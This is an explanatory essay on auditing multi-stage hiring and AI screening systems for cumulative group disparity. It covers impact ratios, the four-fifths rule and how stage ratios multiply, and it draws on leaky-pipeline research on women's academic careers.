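# Auditing multi-stage AI decision systems for cumulative disparity, with lessons from research on the leaky career pipeline

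## Careers and AI decision systems as sequences of gates

Many decisions about people happen in steps. An employer advertises a job, screens the applications, tests some of the applicants, interviews a few and makes an offer. Software now carries out many of these steps. Universities admit students, award doctorates to some of them and years later give tenure to a few of those. Each step deals only with the people who got through the one before it. An audit for cumulative disparity measures whether the steps together leave one group less likely than another to reach the end, and identifies which steps are responsible. Social scientists met the same measurement problem in the 1980s, when they began to ask where science was losing women between college and a professorship. They call this pattern the leaky pipeline.

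### One applicant's path

A graduate who wants a job at a large company first has to see the advertisement, and on a social network an algorithm picks who sees it. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found that the system Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to show job advertisements treats users differently because of their gender, a form of indirect discrimination. Meta rejects the ruling, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). An employer who starts counting at the application will miss this loss, because a woman who never saw the advertisement does not appear in the employer's files.

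A job application form may ask yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country or holds the required qualification. A wrong answer to one of these "kill questions" ends the application. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came across them when it talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, its 2026 report on automated hiring. In the report's *Key findings*, the ICO argues that such a question does not produce a "decision" under data protection law, because the software merely enforces a fixed rule. The distinction makes no difference for measuring disparity, because the question still stops people and may stop more of one group than of another.

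Software then searches her résumé for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores it. If the score is below a set threshold, the software may reject the application before a recruiter sees it, according to the ICO's advice to applicants, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). These scores can be unstable. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International sent identical résumés to identical job listings on two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to its report, *Humanless Resources?*, the scores varied from copy to copy, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

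Some systems rank applicants, with or without a threshold. A ranking becomes a gate only when it is used to exclude people, for example when a recruiter reads only the top 50 names. The appropriate fairness measure depends on what happens next. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring fairness in hiring, recommends checking who ranks near the top if all that matters is being shortlisted, and giving the highest ranks more weight if the order influences later decisions.

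The next gate is an assessment. The ICO describes a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee roles, which asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality test. Other assessments use games. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 games online, and it trained a model for each client by comparing the results of at least 50 people already in the role with random profiles from its own database. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records of about 4 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022 for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as recommendations. On average, 58.2% of the applicants for a position were recommended, and employers typically rejected the rest.

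People used to take over at the shortlist and the interview, but that is changing. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software. The poll found that 52% of employers already use structured AI interviews and that 73% either use them or plan to within a year. Greenhouse also estimates that 97% of applications never reach a conversation. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but if the last one is even roughly right, the early gates decide the outcome of nearly every application.

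A person probably still makes the job offer in most cases. The employers who talked to the ICO used automation mainly early in hiring, before any direct human contact. But the ICO also concluded that many of them were likely relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it, and it saw this problem most clearly when they rejected applicants.

If the graduate gets the job, she may be a candidate for promotion some years later. Software may play a part in that decision too, though the evidence is thinner. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, about 90% said their firms had tools to evaluate workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 11% in Japan. These tools set targets, reward or sanction performance and keep leaderboards, and not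 all of them use AI. The survey did not cover promotion, but it shows that many firms hold software-made performance records that a manager could consult when choosing whom to promote.

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary widely. SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI for recruiting. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell) reports a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, in which 79% said they used AI in hiring, 35% used it to screen or rank applications, and 32% used it to find candidates. The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and neither used a fixed definition of "AI". In SHRM's survey, 60% of the largest organisations used AI somewhere in their HR work, compared with 33% of small ones.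 Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants who meet an automated gate is probably higher than the share of employers who run one.

### The leaky pipeline

*The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline* (Miller and Wai, 2015) traces the leaky pipeline metaphor to a 1983 report by Sue Berryman and a 1993 article by Joe Alper. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) According to the metaphor, women are more likely than men to leave science at several points between the start of college and academic tenure. Their share therefore shrinks from each stage to the next, and no single stage accounts for the whole loss.

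In *Who Will Do Science?* (1983), written for the Rockefeller Foundation, Berryman studied the under-representation of women and ethnic minorities among holders of advanced degrees in science and mathematics. She asked how much of it at each degree level came from persistence, meaning whether students went on to complete degrees, and how much from their choice of field. An auditor of a hiring system faces a similar question. A group can be scarce among those hired because few of its members entered the process, or because many entered and few got through, and the remedies are different.

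Miller and Wai used two national surveys of American graduates to measure one part of the pipeline, from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in the same field. Among people who earned a bachelor's degree in engineering, mathematics, computing or physical science between 1971 and 1975, about 3.2% of the women and 5.1% of the men went on to a doctorate, a ratio of 0.63. The gap had closed among the graduates of 1996 to 2000, when the shares were 2.8% and 3.0%, a ratio of 0.95 and a difference well within sampling error.

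However, many separate events lie between the two degrees, such as choosing to apply, getting a place, finding a supervisor and finishing the thesis. Some are selections by an institution and others are choices by the student, and the ratio combines them. The pipeline metaphor also has critics. For example, *Problematizing the STEM pipeline metaphor* (Cannady, Greenwald and Harris, 2014) questions whether real careers follow the path the metaphor implies.

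### Terms and measures

A *gate* is a decision step that lets some people continue and stops the rest, such as a résumé screen that 1,000 women reach and 450 pass. A *pipeline* is a sequence of gates in which each gate receives only the people who passed the one before. A later assessment can therefore choose among at most 450 women, however good it is. Similarly, when software searches for candidates and then ranks them, even a perfect ranking cannot include a qualified person whom the search missed, as Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*.

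A group's *pass rate* at a gate is the share of its members reaching that gate who get through. If 450 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men pass the screen, the pass rates are 45% and 50%. The *stage impact ratio* is one group's pass rate at a gate divided by the reference group's. With men as the reference group, it is 45/50 = 0.90 here. The *end-to-end impact ratio* is the same calculation for the whole pipeline, using the share of each group's entrants who get through every gate. If 72 of the 1,000 women and 100 of the 1,000 men receive an offer, it is 7.2/10 = 0.72.

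The stage ratio and the end-to-end ratio have different denominators, which causes much of the difficulty in auditing. W₀ and M₀ are the numbers of women and men who enter, W₁ and M₁ are the numbers left after the first gate, and so on. The stage ratio at the second gate is (W₂/W₁) ÷ (M₂/M₁). The end-to-end ratio up to the same point is (W₂/W₀) ÷ (M₂/M₀), which still counts the women stopped at the first gate, whereas the stage ratio leaves them out.

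*Adverse impact* means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intent. An employer whose process ends with offers to 7.2% of women and 10% of men may have adverse impact even if it never considered gender. The usual test in the United States is the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's impact ratio of 0.72 is too low under this rule, while a ratio of 0.90 would be acceptable.

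Following guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96. Differences in small samples often fail this test. If 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men pass, the ratio is only 0.67, but z is about 0.9 and chance could easily explain the gap. Pymetrics had a large number of applications. It recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90 across all jobs. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test.

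Impact ratios don't account for who was qualified. The fairness criterion called *equal opportunity* does, by requiring that qualified people pass at the same rate in every group. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women are qualified, and a screen passes 400 qualified people from each group. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the screen has passed every qualified man and rejected one in five qualified women. Equal opportunity is difficult to measure in practice because someone has to decide who was qualified, and there is often no later evidence about the people a gate rejected.

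*Individual fairness* requires that similar people get similar chances of each outcome, regardless of group. If two applicants have equivalent records but one has a 30% chance of an interview and the other has a 10% chance, the criterion is violated even if the averages for men and women match exactly. Because the criterion concerns chances, different results for similar people do not necessarily violate it. The identical CVs in Privacy International's test got different scores, but their chances are still equal if every applicant faces the same random variation. The finding is good evidence that the scores are unreliable, but it does not establish whether they are also unfair to particular people.

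### Two ways an audit can go wrong

The table follows 1,000 men and 1,000 women through three gates in two invented hiring systems. The men do equally well in both.

| | Men left | Women left, system A | Impact ratio, A | Women left, system B | Impact ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | – |
| After résumé screen | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 350 | 0.70 |
| After assessment | 225 | 180 | 0.89 | 189 | 1.20 |
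| After interview (offer) | 100 | 72 | 0.90 | 84 | 1.00 |
| Whole pipeline | 10% | 7.2% | 0.72 | 8.4% | 0.84 |

An auditor who checks each gate of system A separately finds no ratio below 0.8 and approves all three, but the system as a whole fails because the stage ratios multiply. This mistake is easy to make when a different company supplies each component, since each company can show a clean result for its own part. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) adds that components can interact. A résumé parser that shows no bias alone may contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off.

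An auditor who checks only the final result would miss the disparity in System B's résumé screen. The system's overall ratio of 0.84 is acceptable under the rule, but the screen's ratio is 0.70. The assessment then favours women and makes up part of the difference, perhaps because only the strongest women passed the screen. This later advantage does not help the women whom the screen wrongly rejected, and it may disappear if the employer replaces the assessment but keeps the faulty screen.

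*Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real system. It audits five years of decisions at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, across seven stages, some automated and some run by staff or employers. The service was near parity between women and men overall but had substantial disparities at individual stages.

An auditor therefore needs both kinds of ratio, although the rules give little guidance on choosing between them. Sharma and Molamohammadi find it unclear whether an employer has to meet the four-fifths standard at screening, at interview or at the final hire. Career researchers have four decades of practice with measurement, but they studied people who could choose to leave and institutions whose past decisions nobody could rerun. The operator of an automated screen can test the same résumé again with one detail changed. These differences leave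 open which lessons from careers carry over to software.

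## How small gaps at each gate multiply

In system A, one of the two invented hiring systems above, the gates had impact ratios of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90, and the whole pipeline had a ratio of 0.72. A pipeline's overall ratio is always the product of the ratios at its gates, so several small gaps can produce a large one. *Applied and Filtered* gives the example of a job platform where someone who appears slightly less often in search results may also have a lower chance of a human review.

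### The product rule

With W₀ again standing for the women who enter, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ for those left after each of three gates, the share of women who get through the whole pipeline is

W₃/W₀ = (W₁/W₀) × (W₂/W₁) × (W₃/W₂)

because W₁ and W₂ cancel out. Each fraction on the right is the women's pass rate at one gate. The same equation holds for men, with M in place of W. Dividing the women's equation by the men's gives

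end-to-end impact ratio = R₁ × R₂ × R₃

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the stage impact ratios at the three gates. A longer pipeline just has more factors.

The rule requires each gate's pass rate to be measured among people who passed the gates before it. The gates don't have to be independent. If an interviewer has seen the test scores, for example, any effect of that is already in the interview's pass rate. But a vendor that tests its tool on a standard set of résumés may get a different pass rate from the one inside a company, where earlier gates may have changed the mix of applicants. The product of the ratios from several vendors' reports may therefore be a poor estimate of the end-to-end ratio.

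The reference group also has to stay the same at every stage, but under standard US practice it can change. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) compares every group with whichever group has the highest rate. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on its 1978 guidelines, an employer hires 60% of White applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, so the impact ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. This works well for a single decision, but in system B men did better at the résumé screen and women did better at the assessment, so the reference group would change between stages. An auditor who always divides the lower rate by the higher one would record 0.70, 0.83 and 1.00, which multiply to 0.58. If the auditor keeps men as the reference group, the assessment ratio is 1.20 and the product is the true end-to-end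 ratio, 0.84.

Withdrawals cause a similar problem. Under the EEOC's guidance, a person who voluntarily withdraws no longer counts as an applicant. Suppose 50 of the 450 women who pass system A's screen withdraw before the assessment, and no men do. If the pass rates stay the same, 64 women get offers instead of 72. The three stage ratios still multiply to 0.72, but women entrants now get offers at only 0.64 times the men's rate. The stage ratios leave out the withdrawals, which add a factor of 400/450, or 0.89. An auditor can include this factor by treating the wait before the assessment as a separate gate, regardless of who is responsible for the withdrawals.

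### How quickly the ratio falls

The table shows what happens when every gate has the same ratio. The last column is the nth root of 0.8, where n is the number of gates.

| Number of gates | Whole pipeline if each gate has 0.90 | Whole pipeline if each gate has 0.80 | Ratio each gate needs to keep the whole at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.928 |
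| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.956 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.969 |

A ratio of 0.90 is realistic, since Bommasani and colleagues found that ratio for Black applicants across all of pymetrics' jobs. If an employer had three such gates, Black applicants would get through all of them 0.73 times as often as White applicants, although each gate would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. With seven gates, the number of stages in the Barcelona audit, each would need a ratio of about 0.97 to keep the overall ratio at 0.80. Few employers have enough applicants to reliably tell 0.97 from 0.93 at a single gate.

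The number of gates depends partly on how the process is described. If the employer with system A reported its résumé screen and its assessment as one step, that step would have a ratio of 0.80, right at the four-fifths threshold. Reported separately, the same decisions have ratios of 0.90 and 0.89 and look much better. A fixed threshold for single gates therefore becomes more lenient as the process is divided into more steps, while the end-to-end ratio stays the same.

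### Each gate's share of the total

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

ln(end-to-end ratio) = ln R₁ + ln R₂ + ln R₃

A gate with equal pass rates contributes zero, since ln 1 = 0. The contribution is negative if the gate disadvantages women and positive if it favours them. In system A the contributions are −0.105, −0.118 and −0.105, for a total of about −0.33. The assessment accounts for 36% of the disparity and the other two gates for 32% each. An employer could treat the four-fifths line, ln 0.8 or −0.223, as a limit for the whole pipeline, which system A reaches after its first two gates.

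Percentage shares stop being useful when some gates widen the disparity and others narrow it. System B's screen contributes −0.357 and its assessment +0.182, for a total of −0.174. As percentages, the screen accounts for 205% of the disparity and the assessment for −105%. The arithmetic is correct, but an audit report would do better to print the logarithms or the ratios. If a gate stops every member of a group, its ratio is zero and has no logarithm.

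A gate's share also doesn't predict how many people a repair would help. System A gives offers to 100 men and 72 women, a shortfall of 28. Equalising the screen alone would raise the number of women to 80, the assessment alone to 81, and the interview alone to 80. These gains sum to 25. The employer gets the remaining three offers only by repairing several gates together, because a woman who passes the improved screen can still be lost at the next gate. These figures assume that the other pass rates stay the same after a repair, which they may not.

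### Ratios, percentage points and rejection rates

Audits of hiring software also use differences between selection rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses both the impact ratio and the "statistical parity difference", which is one group's selection rate minus the other's. Percentage points are easier to picture than ratios, but the gaps at each gate do not add up to the gap for the whole pipeline. In system A the gaps are 5 points at the screen, 5 at the assessment and 4.4 at the interview, a total of 14.4, while the gap for the whole pipeline is 2.8 points (10% versus 7.2%).

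The gaps at each gate don't add up to the overall gap because each is a percentage of a different and smaller group. Five points at the assessment affect only the people who passed the screen, and most of them would have failed a later gate anyway. The contributions do sum to the overall 2.8 points if each gap is weighted by the share of people who reach that gate and the share who would pass the remaining ones. Using women's pass rates for the earlier gates and men's for the later gates, the contributions are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 points. Using men's rates for the earlier gates and women's for the later gates, they are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. Neither choice is more correct, so the screen's share in percentage points depends on an arbitrary decision. The logarithmic split doesn't have this problem.

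The difference between two groups' pass rates also depends on how selective a gate is. Pass rates of 81% and 90% differ by 9 points, while pass rates of 9% and 10% differ by 1 point, although both pairs have a ratio of 0.90. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) points out that absolute and relative disparities can move in opposite directions when both groups' rates rise or fall together. If an employer hires 7% of women and 10% of men one year, then 15% and 20% the next, the absolute disparity grows from 3 points to 5, but the relative disparity shrinks because the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.75.

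Ratios of pass rates have a weakness of their own at gates that nearly everyone passes. If 97% of women and 99% of men pass a background check, the ratio is 0.98 and the rates look equal. But the check rejects 3% of women and 1% of men, so a woman is three times as likely to be rejected. The EEOC's guidance has a similar example, in which an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record. This disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of White applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but the agencies would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. (The guidelines themselves may soon go. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and National Law Review gives January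 2027 as the projected effective date.)

The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit considered a real case of this kind in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests of White ones. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, while the rates of positive tests differed almost fivefold. The court noted that one side could describe the gap as a single percentage point and the other as five times the risk, and it found neither description helpful. It relied instead on statistical significance, and the difference was more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce.

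Officers had to pass the test every year, so a small gap in annual pass rates could add up over a career. If the average rates also held among officers who had passed before, about 90% of Black officers and 98% of White officers would pass eight tests in a row, a ratio of 0.92.

The court also showed that the result of the four-fifths rule can depend on which outcome counts as being "selected". It imagined a police force with 500 Black and 1,200 White officers that dismisses 90 Black officers and no White ones. The force meets the rule if "selected" means keeping one's job, because 82% of Black officers and 100% of White officers do. It fails if "selected" means being dismissed, but it would also fail if it had dismissed only one Black officer and no White ones. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, a work on health risks, raises the same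 issue for any yes-or-no outcome and recommends defining the outcome the same way in every comparison.

*Race and Mortality Revisited*, an article on measuring demographic differences, raises a more basic objection. All of these measures change when an outcome becomes more common, even if the groups themselves don't change. In its example, the test scores of two groups follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart. At the higher cut-off, 80% of one group and 63.4% of the other pass, a gap of about 17 points. At the lower one, 95% and 87.4% pass, a gap of about 8 points. Lowering the cut-off improves the ratio of the pass rates from 0.79 to 0.92, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but worsens the ratio of the rejection rates from 1.8 to 2.5.

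This is a good reason not to read an impact ratio as a measure of how much two groups differ in ability or how biased a test is. An audit for cumulative disparity has the narrower purpose of finding how much less often one group gets through, and where that happens. The pass-rate ratio is the best measure for this because it multiplies exactly along the pipeline. The audit should also report rejection rates at any gate that most people pass.

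### Counting only qualified people

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out when the same multiplication applies to equal opportunity, which compares only the qualified people in each group. They call a decision *(1+ε)-equal opportunity* if qualified people in the minority pass at a rate at least 1+ε times the rate of qualified people in the majority. An ε of 0 means the minority is at no disadvantage, and an ε of 0.2 means its qualified members pass at least 20% more often. The definition allows for a boost to correct existing bias, and they suggest that a lawyer or a human resources professional might choose its size.

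Their proof has two gates, an interview and a job offer, and makes three assumptions:

- Among people qualified for the job, the minority's interview rate is at least 1+ε times the majority's.
- Among qualified people who were interviewed, the minority's offer rate is at least 1+δ times the majority's.
- Nobody gets an offer without an interview.

By the last assumption, a qualified person's chance of an offer is their chance of an interview multiplied by their chance of an offer once interviewed. Multiplying the first two inequalities therefore gives the minority an overall rate at least (1+ε)(1+δ) times the majority's. The same algebra applies to shortfalls. If the minority's rate is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 times the majority's at each gate, its overall rate across the two gates is only guaranteed to be at least 0.81 times the majority's.

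The first assumption is harder to satisfy than it looks. It requires judging the interview decision by whether people are qualified for the job, but whoever screens the résumés may only be looking for a good résumé. Bower and colleagues describe a candidate who has the skills for the job but a poor résumé, because nobody gave them guidance on writing one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job well, and 90 of them in the majority but only 60 in the minority have good résumés. The screen passes only people with good résumés, and passes all of them. The interviewer then makes offers to half of the capable people who passed the screen in each group. The majority gets 45 offers and the minority gets 30, a ratio of 0.67 among equally capable people. Both gates would still pass an equal-opportunity audit that used each gate's own definition of "qualified",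 because each gate treats the people it considers qualified the same way in both groups. If "qualified" means able to do the job at both gates, the screen has a ratio of 60/90 and the interview has a ratio of 1, so the product rule gives the correct overall ratio of 0.67.

Bower and colleagues think their assumption is reasonable when one organisation controls both gates. It is much less safe when a vendor builds the screen and an employer hires, since the two may define a good candidate differently.

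The reverse can also happen, with unfair gates making up a pipeline that is fair at the end. Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, note that equal opportunity at every gate is a stronger requirement than equal opportunity at the end. In one of their examples, qualified people in group A pass the first test with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/2, and for group B the two figures are the other way round. If the employer promotes everyone who passes, qualified people in both groups have a 3/8 chance of getting through. (The model assumes that a person's chance on the second test doesn't depend on the result of the first.)

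### Which gate to correct

If the factors simply multiply, a correction should have the same effect at any stage. Bower and colleagues illustrate this with 100 applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority. The same proportion of each group is qualified. The company interviews 20 people and hires 2, and it picks only qualified people. Each factor in the table is the minority's rate divided by the majority's.

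| Case | Factor at interview | Factor at hiring | Expected interviews, majority and minority | Expected hires, majority and minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 15 and 5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 15 and 5 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3 | 19.3 and 0.7 | 1.8 and 0.2 |

In cases 1 and 2 the company hires 5% of minority applicants and 1.7% of majority applicants, whichever gate has the boost. In cases 3 and 4 the two factors cancel out and it hires 2% of each group. These factors correspond to values of ε and δ outside the definition's range of 0 to 1, but the multiplication works for any positive factor as long as no probability exceeds 1. In simulations, the variance of the final result didn't depend on which gate had the boost either. Bower and colleagues suggest that this could matter for policy, since the public may accept preference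 at the interview stage more readily than preference in hiring.

A later gate can make up for an earlier one only to a limited extent, because it cannot pass more people than it receives. Suppose a screen passes 500 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.20. If the next gate passes 40% of the men, 200 men get through, but only 100 women are available. If it passes 10% of the men, 50 get through, and it can still select 50 women. A second gate can fully make up for the first only if the first gate's ratio is at least as high as the men's pass rate at the second. Small pools make correction harder. In case 4, the average number of minority interviewees is 0.7. If each of the 10 minority applicants independently had the same 7% chance of an interview, none would get one in nearly half of all hiring rounds, and no preference at the hiring stage could help. This is why Bower and colleagues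 stress getting the first stage right.

The table also assumes that changing one factor does not affect the other. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that it may. In their model, fewer women than men apply, an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of each, and a manager hires the best people on the shortlist without regard to gender. To shortlist equal numbers, the algorithm has to use a lower cut-off for women, so the shortlisted women score lower on average than the shortlisted men. The effect on hiring then depends on how closely the manager's judgement matches the algorithm's.

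For example, suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, their scores have the same distribution, and the algorithm shortlists the top 100 of each. Women are then shortlisted at 2.33 times the men's rate. If the manager's scores are uncorrelated with the algorithm's, 20 hires will on average be 10 men and 10 women. If the two sets of scores are identical, the hires will on average be 14 men and 6 women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. Women on the shortlist are then hired at 0.43 times the men's rate, which cancels the 2.33. The product rule still holds, but balancing the shortlist has lowered the ratio at the second gate.

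Parasurama and Ipeirotis then simulated equal shortlists using records of nearly 800,000 applicants to eight technology firms. The constraint did not consistently increase the share of women among hires, and its effect varied by type of job, depending mainly on how closely the algorithm and the manager agreed. No firm changed its shortlists, so the simulations don't capture how managers might react to a different set of candidates. But they are good evidence that an employer can't predict the effect of a correction by changing one gate's ratio and multiplying it by the old ratios for the other gates.

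## How career research locates the loss of women

Applying the product rule requires counts of the women and men who reached each gate and of those who passed. Researchers who study careers rarely have these counts and usually know only the proportions of women and men at each rank in a given year. *Breaking the glass door in academia* (Gaiaschi, 2025) cites European Commission figures of this kind. Women earned 47.6% of doctorates in 2021, but held 46.8% of academic posts at grade C, 42% at grade B and 29.7% at grade A, the most senior. The four percentages describe different generations, because many grade A professors earned their doctorates decades ago, when far fewer women did. The decline across grades therefore does not by itself show that women are lost at each step.

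### Stocks and flows

A *stock* is the number of people in a rank at one moment, and a *flow* is the number who join or leave it over a period. A senior stock can be short of women because few entered the career, because many left or missed promotions, or because of *demographic inertia*, the delay before a change in who is hired affects the make-up of senior ranks.

Inertia alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a university appoints the same number of professors every year and each stays for 30 years. Women were 20% of appointments for the first 20 years and 50% for the last ten. They now make up 30% of the professors, about the same as the European figure for grade A, even though the university now appoints women and men equally and no woman has left early. If it keeps appointing them equally, women will make up half of the professors in another 20 years.

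### What to expect without current bias

*Leaks in the pipeline* (Shaw and Stanton, 2012) estimates how much of the shortage of women in American science and engineering came from inertia, the lasting effect of fewer women having started in earlier years. The model has five pools: undergraduates, graduate students, postdoctoral fellows, assistant professors and tenured professors. People spend some years in a pool, then move to the next one or leave academia. In the baseline version, women and men move on and leave at the same rates, so any shortage of women comes from inertia. Shaw and Stanton compared this baseline with National Science Foundation data for 1979 to 2006.

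Women's actual share of professors stayed below the baseline when Shaw and Stanton varied the time as an assistant professor from 4 to 8 years and the time as a tenured professor from 20 to 30, so inertia was only part of the explanation. To find where the rest arose, they calculated an expected share for each step separately. The table gives their results for 2006 across all of science and engineering. The last column, their "inertial effect", matches the actual share divided by the expected share, apart from rounding.

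| Pool | Expected share of women | Actual share of women | Inertial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 49% | 43% | 0.89 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 42% | 33% | 0.79 |
| Assistant professors | 39% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Tenured professors | 18% | 19% | 1.09 |

Women's share was by far the lowest among tenured professors, at 19%, but the step to tenure had no shortfall. The 19% reflected who had been an assistant professor in earlier years. The largest shortfall was between graduate school and the first faculty job. Someone who looked for the problem where women's share was lowest would have investigated tenure decisions instead of this earlier step.

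The inertial effect compares shares of women, so it is not an impact ratio, but an auditor can convert one into the other. If women are a share s of the people available and a share t of the people who move up, the stage impact ratio is

[t/(1−t)] ÷ [s/(1−s)]

because t/(1−t) is the number of women per man after the gate and s/(1−s) is the number before it. With s = 0.39 and t = 0.28, the ratio is about 0.61, noticeably worse than 0.71. The conversion can also change which field looks worst. At the same step, the inertial effect was 0.47 in mathematics and computing and 0.64 in psychology. But women were expected to be 37% of assistant professors in mathematics and were 17%, while in psychology the figures were 73% and 46%. The impact ratios are about 0.35 and 0.32, so psychology had the slightly larger gap. These are approximations, since the shares describe everyone in the rank and therefore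 include people's departures after their appointment.

The model cannot explain why the step to a faculty job lost women. Shaw and Stanton cite one study in which women were slightly more likely than men to get interviews and offers, but were a much smaller share of applicants than of new PhDs. That would mean the loss happened before employers made their first decision. They also cite experiments that found bias in how people judged applicants' records. Over the three decades of data, most steps moved closer to the baseline, though the step into faculty jobs remained the worst. The other bottleneck they identified was the choice of undergraduate subject, which comes before all the pools in the table.

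### Hiring compared with attrition

*Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* (LaBerge, Wapman and colleagues, 2024) uses data closer to a full record of people entering and leaving each field. The data follow 268,769 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 111 fields at PhD-granting American universities from 2011 to 2020. The researchers inferred gender from first names. They counted anyone who joined a field as a hire and anyone who left it as attrition, whether that person retired, went into industry or moved to a university abroad.

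They first split the yearly change in women's share into two parts. If a field has n_w women and n_m men, and hires h_w women and h_m men, the hiring effect is

(n_w + h_w)/(n_w + h_w + n_m + h_m) − n_w/(n_w + n_m)

The formula for the attrition effect is the same, except that it subtracts the people who left instead of adding the hires. LaBerge and colleagues added up the yearly effects and found that hiring raised women's share in 106 of the 111 fields and attrition raised it in 82. Hiring had the larger effect in about 90% of fields.

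It seems odd that departures should raise women's share when women leave more often than men of the same career age. The explanation is that the retiring generation is mostly male. Take an invented field of 1,000 people:

| | In the field | Leave this year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Younger women | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Older men | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Older women | 50 | 12 | 24% |

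Women leave at a higher rate than men in both age groups. But most of the men are near retirement, so 13% of all the men leave and only 9% of all the women, and women's share of the field rises from 30% to 31%. Someone who compared only the overall rates would conclude that the field was better at keeping women. LaBerge and colleagues therefore use the term *gendered attrition* only when women and men at the same career stage leave at different rates.

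To estimate the effect of gendered attrition, researchers simulated faculty turnover from 2011 to 2020 with women and men at the same risk of leaving at each career age. The simulation started with the actual faculty of 2011 and kept the observed hiring trends. Because chance affects who leaves in any year, they ran it 500 times for each field and compared the results with the actual faculty of 2020. Across all fields, gendered attrition had led to an estimated net loss of 1,378 women from American universities, equal to the faculty of 72 average departments but only 0.67% of the professoriate. Women's actual share of the faculty was 1.35 percentage points lower than in the simulations in STEM and 1.99 points lower in other fields.

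The results for single fields are weaker. Sixteen fields differed significantly from the simulations, but with 111 tests at the 10% level, chance alone would produce about 11. The direction of the differences is more convincing than their number, because fifteen fields had lost women and only one, gender studies, had lost men, whereas chance would tend to split them evenly.

LaBerge and colleagues then projected women's share to 2060 under five assumptions. The table gives the average change across 11 broad areas of study.

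| Women's share of new hires | Risk of leaving | Change in women's share, 2020–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2011–2020 | As observed | +2.8 points |
| As in 2011–2020 | Equal at each career age | +4.5 points |
| Rises by 0.5 points a year | As observed | +16.7 points |
| Rises by 0.5 points a year | Equal at each career age | +18.4 points |
| Half, starting immediately | As observed | +9.9 points |

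Equalising attrition adds 1.7 percentage points to women's share of the faculty, with or without the change in hiring. In the natural sciences, equal attrition alone would bring that share to only 34.4% after 40 years. Raising women's share of new hires by half a point a year adds 13.9 points, and in the median field that share had already risen at close to this rate between 2011 and 2020.

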